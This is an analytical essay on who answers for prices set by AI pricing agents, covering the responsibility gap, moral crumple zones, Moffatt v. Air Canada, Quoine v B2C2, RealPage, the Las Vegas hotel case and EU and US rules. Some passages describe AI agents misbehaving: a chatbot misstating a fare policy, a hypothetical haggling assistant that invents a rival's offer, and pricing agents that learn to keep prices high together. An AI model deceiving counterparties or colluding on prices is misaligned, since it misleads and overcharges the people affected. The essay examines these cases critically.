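| Useful machines have to learn on the job, so they make mistakes on the job. | Often false, because a firm can train an agent in a simulation and freeze it before launch. |
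| People can't supervise the machine, because it knows more, works too fast or would cost too much to watch. | True of single prices at a large retailer, less so of monthly totals. |
| Society can't do without such machines. | Doubtful. |

If all five claims hold, blaming the programmer or operator would be unjust, which leaves a gap in morality and law. But Matthias uses examples like planetary exploration and medical diagnosis to defend the claim that society needs these machines. A shop doesn't need hourly kettle prices in the same way. It can go back to weekly prices and earn a little less, so someone freely chose to use a learning agent.

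One possible reply to Matthias is that whoever set an agent's objective and limits and decided to release it is answerable for those choices, even if she couldn't foresee a particular price. If tests show that 1% of the agent's prices are wrong, a manager who releases it on 40,000 products can expect about 400 wrong prices. Not knowing which ones will be wrong doesn't excuse her for releasing it without a price floor.

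Matthias anticipates part of this in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't make an error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. That is fair for a single error, but someone deciding on a release needs to know the error rate. In another footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers, though it may have had no safe alternative to sell. Unlike that manufacturer, a shop usually has a safe alternative.

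### Harm within every limit

The reply is easy to apply where somebody failed to set a limit. Candelon and colleagues give the example of Ticketmaster, citing a US Senate finding that the number of dynamically priced tickets the company sold for North American concerts rose by more than 700% between 2019 and 2022. They say the algorithm worked as designed, but "no one had defined how far was too far". If that is right, the people who could have set a limit are answerable.

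Responsibility is harder to assign when the limits were sensible and the agent kept to them. Suppose a jar of sugar-free jam costs a shop €2 and sells for €3, the most profitable price if the elasticity of demand is −3. The agent learns from sales that the elasticity for this jam is only −2.5 and raises the price to €3.33, which is below the ceiling of €3.50 and within the weekly limit on changes. Many of the buyers have diabetes and few alternatives, and they now pay 11% more. Nobody at the shop knew or decided that these customers would pay more.

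A profit-maximising agent charges more wherever buyers are less likely to go elsewhere, so anyone who understands that objective can expect it to raise prices for some group of people with little choice. Matthias's argument seems to fit this case because no person knew that the product would be jam, but the manager who chose the objective could have foreseen that something like this would happen.

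The reply is weaker when the kind of harm is new. If two shops' agents had learned not to undercut each other in 2010, long before economists showed in simulations that pricing algorithms could learn this, blaming the managers would be unfair. Matthias is right that there is a gap here, but it closes once the risk is known, as it is for a manager who sets up the same agent today. The gap also applies only to blame, since the two shops could still return the extra profit and explain how they got it.

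### The moral crumple zone

When nobody clearly owns a decision, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they thought it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish finds a similar pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice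 blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage drew attention away from the designers and managers who had made such mistakes likely. She relies on a few famous accidents and writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, so her article can't show how common the pattern is or how courts treat it.

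Zalando's country managers approve discounts in batches of thousands, and other retailers could easily do the same with all their prices. Suppose a manager approves 5,000 price changes in 20 minutes, about a quarter of a second each. She checks that the average price hasn't moved much. One of the changes cuts the price of a kettle from €50 to €4.50. This lowers the average by less than a cent, so her check can't detect it, but the log records that she approved it.

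Candelon and colleagues say that having people decide on prices that software only recommended preserved "a clear line of accountability". But that line could easily lead to the wrong person. This manager has formal authority over 5,000 prices but little real control over almost any of them. She should answer for the average price, which she could check. Whoever designed an approval screen that shows only the average should answer for the kettle's price. If the screen had listed the ten largest changes, the kettle would have been near the top, and missing it would have been her fault.

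Elish also describes accidents that didn't produce a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that a pricing manager is most exposed to blame when a mistake is sudden and public, such as a kettle mispriced at €4.50 in a listing that thousands of people share online. A slow rise in the price of jam leaves more time to find out who made which decisions.

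People can also protect themselves by blaming the machine, as Zillow's chief executive may have done after the company lost money on houses. Air Canada tried a similar defense before a tribunal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare within a week, but the airline refused the claim.

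In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

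Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which is narrower than a rule that a firm pays for whatever its software tells customers. The claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance by the customer, and a loss. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal didn't have to consider how much care is enough. If a language-model agent misquoted one price in 10,000, a firm that could show it had tested the agent thoroughly and corrected errors the same day could argue that it took reasonable care. If the firm won, the customer would bear the loss.

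The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a misleading statement rather than enforcing a bargain, so the decision doesn't settle whether a price an agent agrees to while haggling is binding as a contract. A customer who talked an agent into selling a truck for $1 would struggle to show that he reasonably relied on the offer. Someone who gets a quote of €38 for a €50 kettle has a better case, because shops do sell kettles at such prices.

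In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the Moffatt ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions seem right. The ruling is good evidence that "the chatbot said it" is a poor defence, but it gives little guidance on an agent that negotiates.

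### Quoine v B2C2

A much larger dispute in Singapore involved software on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers that kept trading going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin, and nobody got a warning because the alert was off.

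Over the next six days the remaining orders ran out. Quoine's system then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Software run by the trading firm B2C2 offered ether at 10 bitcoin each when there were too few other orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin instead of about 12. Quoine's system did not check whether customers could pay, and it spent some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one who had about 13.5.

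Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms said that a filled order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake, so the contracts shouldn't count. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on breach of contract, by four judges to one.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. No person on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority chose the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, and asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether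 he meant to take advantage of that.

The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority saw no reason to disagree. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed Quoine's exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

Two parts of the reasoning matter for pricing agents. The majority held that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, because programmers "are not expected to be prophets". This resembles the reply to Matthias, under which a manager can answer for the jam without having thought about jam specifically, although the court was deciding whether contracts were valid, not who deserved blame. The majority also counted knowledge gained at any time until the contract is made. If the person running the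 software learns of a fault and leaves the software on to profit from it, that counts against her, and so does deliberately ignoring the obvious.

Suppose a reseller's program bought 80 of the 200 kettles at €4.50. If its programmer designed it to look for pricing errors, the majority's test would help the shop cancel the order. If he designed it to buy any kettle under €30, with clearance sales in mind, the shop would probably have to deliver, however absurd €4.50 looks.

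Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, relied mainly on the absurdity of the price, which he thought would have shown any human that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown within hours. Singapore Law Review summarises his test as allowing a court to set a contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. That prevents windfalls from broken software, but it leaves traders less certain about which deals will stand, because a mistake is harder to recognise in a price 50% above the market rate than in one 250 times that rate.

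The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic, which the Singapore Court of Appeal defined as always producing the same output from the same input. Boonen had typed in the 10-bitcoin price, so a court could sensibly ask why he chose it. With an agent that keeps learning, there may be no such choice to examine. An agent that stopped learning before launch meets the court's definition, but its programmer never picked its prices either. The majority's reasoning allows a court to ask instead what the person running the agent knew from tests and alerts. Mance's test would be easier to apply because it does not require anyone to have written the price.

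Both decisions fit even less well when two agents negotiate. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes an AI assistant that offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. Suppose the assistant invents a cheaper offer from a rival, and the provider's agent grants a discount. Somebody would then have to decide whether software can "reasonably rely" on a statement, and what the two agents' developers knew about a conversation neither saw.

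### Retailer, supplier and model developer

A retailer's agent may run on software from one company that uses a language model from another. Under the reasoning in Moffatt, the customer can claim from the company whose website gave the price, without having to work out which company made the mistake. The decision doesn't mention who built Air Canada's chatbot, so it is no guide to how the companies should divide the cost afterwards.

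Matthias's account of the operating manual is a fair starting point, even though he thinks it no longer fits learning machines. A supplier can't list every price its agent will set, but it can state how often the agent makes errors in tests, what the limits cover and what happens when data are missing. A retailer that uses the agent knowing this accepts those risks, while the supplier remains responsible for any risks it knew about and didn't disclose.

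| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The objective, limits, cost data and range of products | Unsuitable or missing limits, and risks it knew about and accepted |
| Software supplier | The pricing method, checks, default settings and updates | Faults, unannounced changes and false claims about what the limits do |
| Model developer | The language model and its versions | Weaknesses it knew about and didn't disclose, and changes without notice |

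The supplier should pay if it promised that the price floor applies everywhere and an update then stops the floor from applying to bulk uploads, but the retailer should pay if it left the floor blank. If the model developer replaces a model and the agent starts granting twice as many refunds, who should pay depends partly on whether the developer gave notice and whether the supplier then reran its tests.

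Contracts won't necessarily follow this division. Under Quoine's terms, users traded at their own risk and Quoine accepted no responsibility for their losses. A small shop may have no chance to change a supplier's standard terms, which can leave it with a loss it can't prevent cheaply. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 client shops, and each loses €500 a year to the same kind of error. The supplier could add a check for €50,000, while a shop would have to spend €2,000 to build its own. No shop will spend that much to save €500 in a year, and a supplier that bears none of the €500,000 total loss has little reason to act unless its clients threaten to leave. If the supplier had to pay even a fifth of the loss, it would owe €100,000, twice what the check costs.

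Where a term appears also matters. Quoine had stated on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", which was the term it needed. But the statement was in a risk notice, and the judges held that it wasn't part of the contract. A shop that wants the right to cancel mispriced orders should put it in the terms that customers accept at checkout, as far as consumer law allows.

Access to logs can decide who wins a pricing dispute. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document with its conditions of carriage, but didn't provide the relevant part, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the defence. The airline also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that this evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 a flight. A retailer could be in the same position if its supplier has deleted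 the logs or won't release them.

The contract should let the retailer keep its own copy of the logs for at least as long as a customer can sue, even if the retailer changes supplier. If the agent uses a language model, the copy needs to include the messages, the instructions in force and the model version, because running the same request again may produce a different answer. Suppliers may object that logs expose trade secrets. An independent examiner could address that in a dispute, but would probably cost too much for a dispute over a C$650 fare.

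### One mistaken price, with names

The overnight sale of 200 kettles shows how a firm could assign these duties in advance. Suppose the pricing manager had set a floor of cost plus 20%, which should have been €36. Nobody had entered the new kettle's cost, and the software treated the missing cost as zero, so the floor was also zero. An alert went to the duty manager at 1 a.m., after 40 sales, and she stopped the agent at 7 a.m.

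| Duty | Owner | Record the owner must leave | What the record shows here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Commercial director | The aim, what the firm gives up for it, and a review date | She chose to undercut rivals on kettles to win customers, at a lower margin |
| Limits | Pricing manager | Each limit, the reason for it, and what happens when data are missing | Cost plus 20%, with no rule for a missing cost |
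| Release | Head of engineering | Test results, products covered, known faults, and who can stop the agent | No test on products without a cost |
| Incident | Duty manager | The time of each alert and action, orders affected, the cause, and what customers were told | Six hours between the alert and the stop |

The director made a legitimate choice that didn't require selling kettles at €4.50. The pricing manager and the head of engineering each missed something they could have caught. The duty manager seems most at fault, because 160 of the 200 sales came after the alert. But if she received 300 alerts that night, or needed the director's permission to stop the agent, she is the crumple zone, and the fault lies with whoever designed the alerts or wrote that rule.

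Dividing the blame into percentages wouldn't work, because the amounts that each safeguard would have saved add up to far more than the €5,100 loss. A correct price from the data company, a rule for missing costs or a proper test would each have prevented the whole loss, and stopping the agent at 1 a.m. would have prevented €4,080 of it. These amounts are useful for deciding what to fix, but who pays depends on the contracts. If the data company's contract limits claims to one month's fee of €300, and the shop honours every order, the shop bears €4,800. It may recover some of that from the software supplier if the manual didn't mention that a missing cost produces a price floor of zero.

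Candelon and colleagues recommend that firms write a "pricing constitution" that sets out which data an agent may use, how far prices may vary between groups of customers, when a person must approve a change, and which long-term measures can override short-term margin. The document would be more useful if it also named the person responsible for each rule. Those people need the information and power to do the job, or they will be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. For example, if the head of engineering needs the commercial director's permission to postpone a release, the director should be the person named as responsible for that decision.

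## What does the law require of firms that automate pricing?

A pricing manager's power to overrule the software gives a firm only limited legal protection. If rivals have agreed on prices, an override that nobody uses is no defence. If they haven't agreed, American competition law usually allows their pricing, whether or not anyone can intervene. Consumer rules depend mostly on whether the seller used personal data and told the buyer so. European data protection law gives people a right to human involvement in some automated decisions, but that right seldom covers the prices of everyday goods.

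### Why American law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm can't conspire with itself, so a shop that decides alone to charge a high price doesn't break Section 1, however it reached that price. Section 2 bans monopolisation and rarely applies to two shops that share a market.

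An agreement needn't be written or spoken. Courts can infer one from circumstances, but not merely from rivals behaving alike. Two shop owners who promise each other to charge €50 for a kettle break the law, even if one of them cheats the next day. They don't break it if, without any such promise, each stays at €50 because she expects the other to match any cut. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism.

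Buyers pay the same €50 in both cases, so the distinction needs a justification. The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic one in 1962. A court can order competitors to stop making agreements, but it can hardly order a shop owner to set prices without thinking about how her rival will respond.

If competitors agree to fix prices, using software to carry out the agreement doesn't make it legal. David Topkins, a director of a company that sold posters through an online marketplace, arranged prices directly with competitors. They also agreed to use complementary algorithms to keep prices in line with the deal. He pleaded guilty to a felony in *United States v. Topkins* (2015), according to a summary for retailers on the legal site Mondaq. An override couldn't have helped him, because the offence was the agreement itself.

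### The Las Vegas hotels

The law is harder to apply when rivals use the same software without talking to each other. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), published by FindLaw, travellers sued hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip that had all licensed pricing software from one company, now owned by Cendyn. The company's main product, GuestRev, recommended room prices at least once a day. A hotel could put it on "autopilot", which sent the prices straight to the hotel's own system. Staff needed special permission to override recommendations, but the hotel didn't have to follow them.

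The travellers alleged that Cendyn advertised an acceptance rate of 90%. If five hotels each accepted recommendations at that rate, independently of one another, all five would follow the software about 59% of the time. One supplier would then determine much of the Strip's pricing, even though each hotel kept its right to refuse.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still ruled for the hotels. The travellers had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, so the court considered only the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn. It held that these licences didn't restrain competition for hotel rooms. Hotels that buy the same market research still have a reason to undercut each other, and the licences left each hotel free to charge what it liked. A high acceptance rate might only mean that hotels trusted the recommendations or found them convenient.

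In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court gave weight to the hotels' formal authority over prices and little to the software's real authority. But it set limits on how far the right to refuse can protect a firm. Three footnotes matter for anyone designing a pricing system:

- Hotels that agree with each other to follow recommendations can be liable even if the recommendations aren't binding.
- The analysis might change if the supplier shared one hotel's confidential information with the others.
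- The court didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives a third party binding control over its prices.

The last point makes full delegation to an outside supplier legally riskier than default automation, at least until a court settles it.

The U.S. Justice Department had backed the travellers. It argued that competitors who jointly use an algorithm to set their starting prices can break Section 1 even if their final prices differ, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explains. It also argued that a supplier can invite competitors to act together and they can accept by signing up, without dealing with one another directly.

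An older case gives some support to the point about starting prices. In it, a court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that circulated a non-binding price list. Suppose dealers agree to start at $20,000 and then give a typical buyer 5% off, so she pays $19,000. If competition had pushed the starting price down to $18,500, the same discount would have brought her price to $17,575. The Ninth Circuit accepted that such a list can be illegal, but said the car dealers had agreed to use theirs and the travellers no longer had a comparable claim.

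The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, objects that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. The worry is fair for software whose recommendations nearly everyone follows. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*), so the ruling stands in the western states but isn't binding elsewhere.

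### RealPage and the pressure to accept

RealPage is the largest American supplier of rent-pricing software for apartment buildings. Unlike the software in the Las Vegas case, its two main products used confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases and expected occupancy, to recommend rents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's case that landlords broke Section 1 by sharing this data through RealPage and by using software designed to align their prices.

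Private data matters because a secret price cut is one of the main ways to compete in a market with few sellers. If a landlord quietly offers one month free, her rivals may take a while to notice. But if the software that prices their apartments uses data from her new leases, it can adjust their rents much sooner, and she has less to gain from the offer.

The government and several states also alleged that the right to reject a rent meant little in practice. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) says that the company used several strategies to get property managers to accept its recommendations automatically. The settlement terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) deal with this directly:

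| Feature | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Each user must set its own limits, including the largest rise or fall in rent |
| Overrides | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede them |
| Incentives | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its prices, or its own staff for persuading them |
| Rivals' private data | RealPage generally may not use it when recommending a rent, and may train models only on data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
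| Price range | Users must be able to let recommendations fall below the range as far as they can rise above it |

The last term deals with an alleged bias towards higher rents. Suppose the range based on rivals' rents is $1,800 to $2,200. The old software allegedly wouldn't recommend less than $1,800, but it could recommend more than $2,200. If a landlord now allows rents up to 5% above the range, or $2,310, she must also be able to allow rents down to 5% below it, or $1,710.

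The settlement allows landlords to automate rents by default, without requiring a person to approve each one, as long as each landlord chooses the limits. This puts human control over the few decisions that affect many prices. The weakness is that landlords may not choose the limits carefully. If most of them enter the same 5% because a colleague suggested it, their independence will be mostly formal.

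RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement (Fortune, 2025). A court-appointed monitor will check its compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for up to seven years. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved the deal. Because the case was settled, the deal shows what the government was willing to accept but doesn't establish that the old features were illegal.

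Courts may still decide that in other cases. The North Carolina court refused to dismiss the states' claims against RealPage, so the claims can go forward, but the states still have to prove them (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). The District of Columbia has its own case, but a judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

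In Tennessee, renters have settled with 41 landlords for $359.9 million. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court approved the deal on 15 October. The deal leaves out RealPage, and the case against it continues, according to the Swedish business site Realtid in *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, so Strupp's headline goes too far in saying the case has wrapped up. The landlords deny breaking the law. The group includes millions of renters, so the average payment will be less than $180 even before legal fees.

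### California's rule on coercion

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's competition statute to cover "common pricing algorithms" and made pressure to accept a price unlawful in itself. A common pricing algorithm is a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The data doesn't have to be confidential, so software that only collects rivals' public prices can qualify.

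The statute bars a firm from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It also bars a firm from using or distributing one if the firm coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. This second ban applies even if competitors have no agreement.

AB 325 doesn't define coercion, so the term could be read broadly or narrowly. A supplier that threatens to cut off a shop for rejecting its prices seems clearly covered. A supplier that gives a 20% discount on its fee to shops that accept nine in ten of its prices is harder to classify. RealPage's settlement would forbid that discount, but a California court might decide that a reward isn't coercion.

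The Las Vegas hotels might well win under this law too. GuestRev would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, but the travellers didn't show that Cendyn forced anyone to accept its prices. It would be easier for them to revive the claim that the hotels agreed with each other. Under AB 325, a complaint under the state statute has to make an agreement plausible, but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps plaintiffs get past the first stage of a case and obtain internal emails and settings, though they still have to prove the agreement in the end.

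The summary for retailers on Mondaq advises firms to keep final authority over prices with a person and to make overrides easy. This is sensible, but if a manager approves 5,000 prices in 20 minutes, her approvals are weak evidence that the firm priced independently, and they are no defence if the firm agreed with a rival to follow the software.

### Europe: the firm answers for its software

A violation of Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires some form of coordination, but this includes "concerted practices", where firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. The European Commission's *Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) say that a firm is still liable for illegal pricing when an algorithm sets the prices, and compare the algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control.

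The EU Court of Justice considered something close to an override in *Eturas* (2016). More than 30 Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message about limiting online discounts to 3%, then changed the system to apply the limit. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but they had to take extra technical steps to do so.

The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by publicly distancing itself from the limit, reporting it to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts. A history of overriding the limit could therefore be a defence, but an unused power to override it would help little. The technical limit alone didn't prove that an agency knew about the message, so an agency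 that didn't know was in a better position.

A firm may also be liable for what an outside supplier does. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the same court held that a company whose independent contractor had helped to rig bids could be liable if the company in fact controlled the contractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. By the same reasoning, a shop that buys a pricing engine advertised as a way for competitors to "end price wars together" would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

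None of this makes every high price illegal. European law lets firms adapt to what they see their competitors doing. Under the Commission's comparison with an employee, the firm is responsible for an infringement, but whoever alleges the infringement must still prove it.

### Telling customers about personalised prices

Consumer rules mostly cover personalised pricing. In the United States, the main new ones apply when a seller uses a shopper's data, whether or not a person approved the price.

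| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | A notice with the price when an algorithm set it using the shopper's personal data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland's 2026 law | Covered food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to set higher food prices, with some exceptions | Enacted |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | Disclosure of personalised price increases online, and limits on some uses in shops | Enacted, with rules starting on 1 October 2026 |
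| Federal Trade Commission policy | Disclosure that a price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used, where customers expect a common price | Proposed in August 2026 |

The consultancy Ankura summarises the last three on Mondaq. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times still described the federal policy as a proposal in late October 2026. Even in final form, it would only explain how the Commission interprets an existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and a court could disagree.

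New York's required notice reads: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The seller doesn't have to say which data it used or whether the shopper is paying more than other people. Swant (2026) writes in *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws* that New York's law restricts the use of browsing history and location to set prices, but the law only requires disclosure. Shoppers who see the notice on every product in every shop may soon stop reading it.

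It is also unclear how the New York law applies when software does the shopping. Swant asks whether it covers prices that a seller's agent sends to a buyer's agent as data no person sees. The New York attorney general's office declined to give specifics. A notice in such a message would be useful only if the buyer's agent passed it on or took it into account.

New York's Act does not require companies to disclose price tests that assign shoppers to prices at random, as Instacart said its tests did. New York's attorney general still wrote to Instacart to ask for details of the tests.

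Ankura, which sells advice on pricing, recommends keeping one public price and personalising only the discounts. Customers may well prefer that, but it needn't change what anyone pays. A shop can sell a kettle for €50 but charge €55 to customers who rarely compare prices. Or it can set the public price at €55 and send everyone else a €5 coupon, and the same people will pay €55. How much Maryland's law protects customers therefore depends heavily on its exceptions for certain loyalty discounts and promotions.

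Older consumer law can also apply. California prosecutors sued Target in 2022, alleging that its app raised prices once shoppers entered a store. Target agreed to pay $5 million and stop using location technology to increase prices, according to the Los Angeles Times, although it denied personalising prices based on a customer's data or behaviour.

The European Union has required a similar notice since May 2022. Under its Consumer Rights Directive, a seller must tell an online buyer before the sale if it personalised the price using automated decision-making. Ordinary dynamic pricing is exempt, so a shop that raises the price of a kettle from €50 to €55 at noon for everyone needn't say anything. But the shop must tell Anna that her price is personalised if it charges only her €55 because her browsing history suggests she won't look elsewhere.

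A shop might avoid the European duty by having an employee approve the price. If software recommends €55 for Anna and an employee clicks "accept", the shop could argue that a person made the decision. A court might reject that argument, particularly if the employee accepts every recommendation, but the directive's wording gives it some support. New York's Act has no exemption for a price that an employee has approved.

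### When does a person have to be involved?

The strongest European right to human involvement comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

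Paying €5 more for a kettle is very unlikely to be significant enough for the right to apply. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities say that prohibitively high prices could be significant enough if they effectively shut someone out of a product or service. The right also covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply when a price rises for everyone because stock is low.

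Where Article 22 does apply, the same guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider the relevant data, so a token approval isn't enough. The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), about a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks. It held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

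The reasoning could apply to recommendation mode. Suppose an insurer's software proposes a premium for each applicant, and employees accept 99% of the proposals. If a very high premium in effect excludes an applicant, the insurer might not be able to avoid Article 22 by pointing to the employee who approved it. In *Gibson*, by contrast, a high acceptance rate didn't matter because the hotels were free to refuse. The two laws have different aims, so they don't contradict each other, but a firm can't assume that one approval screen satisfies both.

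The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems on its "high-risk" list, which includes software that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and software that evaluates people's creditworthiness. Firms will have to use these systems in a way that lets trained people understand, monitor and overrule them. Ordinary retail pricing isn't on the list, so the Act doesn't require a supermarket to have a person check its prices. If a shop uses a language model to haggle, a separate provision requires the developer to design the system so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

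European law requires human involvement for a few prices that can seriously affect someone's life, and leaves the rest to the firm. This division is reasonable, because a legal duty to review every supermarket price would produce thousands of quick approvals and little protection.

### An agent that learns to keep prices high

These rules are weakest where two agents learn separately not to undercut each other. For example, a manager told her agent to maximise long-run profit, and her price drifted from the competitive €1.47 to €1.93 because a rival's agent was doing the same. She never contacted the rival, and the two firms use different suppliers and no private data.

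She has probably broken no law. Section 1 doesn't apply without an agreement, even if she works out what is happening and leaves the agent running. AB 325 doesn't apply because the firms share no algorithm and nobody has coerced anyone. In Europe she is responsible for her agent as she would be for an employee, but an employee could also legally watch the rival's prices and decide not to undercut them. Every buyer sees the same price, so the rules on personalised pricing don't apply either. An override doesn't change any of this.

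The closest thing to a court test is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Amazon. The Commission can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. It alleges that Amazon used a tool called Project Nessie to find products whose prices it could raise because competitors were likely to follow, and that this brought in more than $1 billion in excess profit. Amazon says the Commission "grossly mischaracterize[s]" the tool. According to Amazon, Nessie was meant to stop price-matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and the company scrapped it because it didn't work. The trial is due in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. A win for the Commission wouldn't settle the manager's case, because nobody designed her agent to exploit rivals' reactions, as people allegedly designed Nessie to do.

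The best argument for extending liability is that software weakens Turner's old objection, because a court can order a firm to retrain an agent but can't order a shop owner to stop thinking about her rival. Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) makes a related argument. Investigators can't read a manager's mind, but they can examine an algorithm's code or test it on invented market data. If the algorithm responds to every price cut with a week of very low prices and then raises them again, they have found the punishment that keeps rivals from competing. Harrington proposes banning pricing algorithms with such properties, so that a case wouldn't need evidence of communication.

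Incentives are another reason to hold firms liable. If only agreements are illegal, a firm can get the profits of a cartel by buying capable software and not asking how it works. Liability would give the firm a reason to test the agent before using it.

One argument against liability is that a high price is poor evidence of collusion. Researchers know the competitive price in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula. In a real market, a price may have risen because costs went up or because the software forecasts demand better than people did. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 markets, and pricing agents are holding prices up in ten of them. A test that catches eight of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag about 58 markets, 50 of them by mistake. The test would do much better if the regulator screened only markets where two or three sellers use similar software. If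 agents were holding prices up in one in five of 1,000 such markets, the test would flag 160 correctly and 40 by mistake.

The outcome also depends on the rival's agent, so a firm could test its own agent honestly and then become liable because a rival changed its own agent's settings. A rule against reacting to rivals would also prohibit useful behaviour, such as matching a competitor's price cut.

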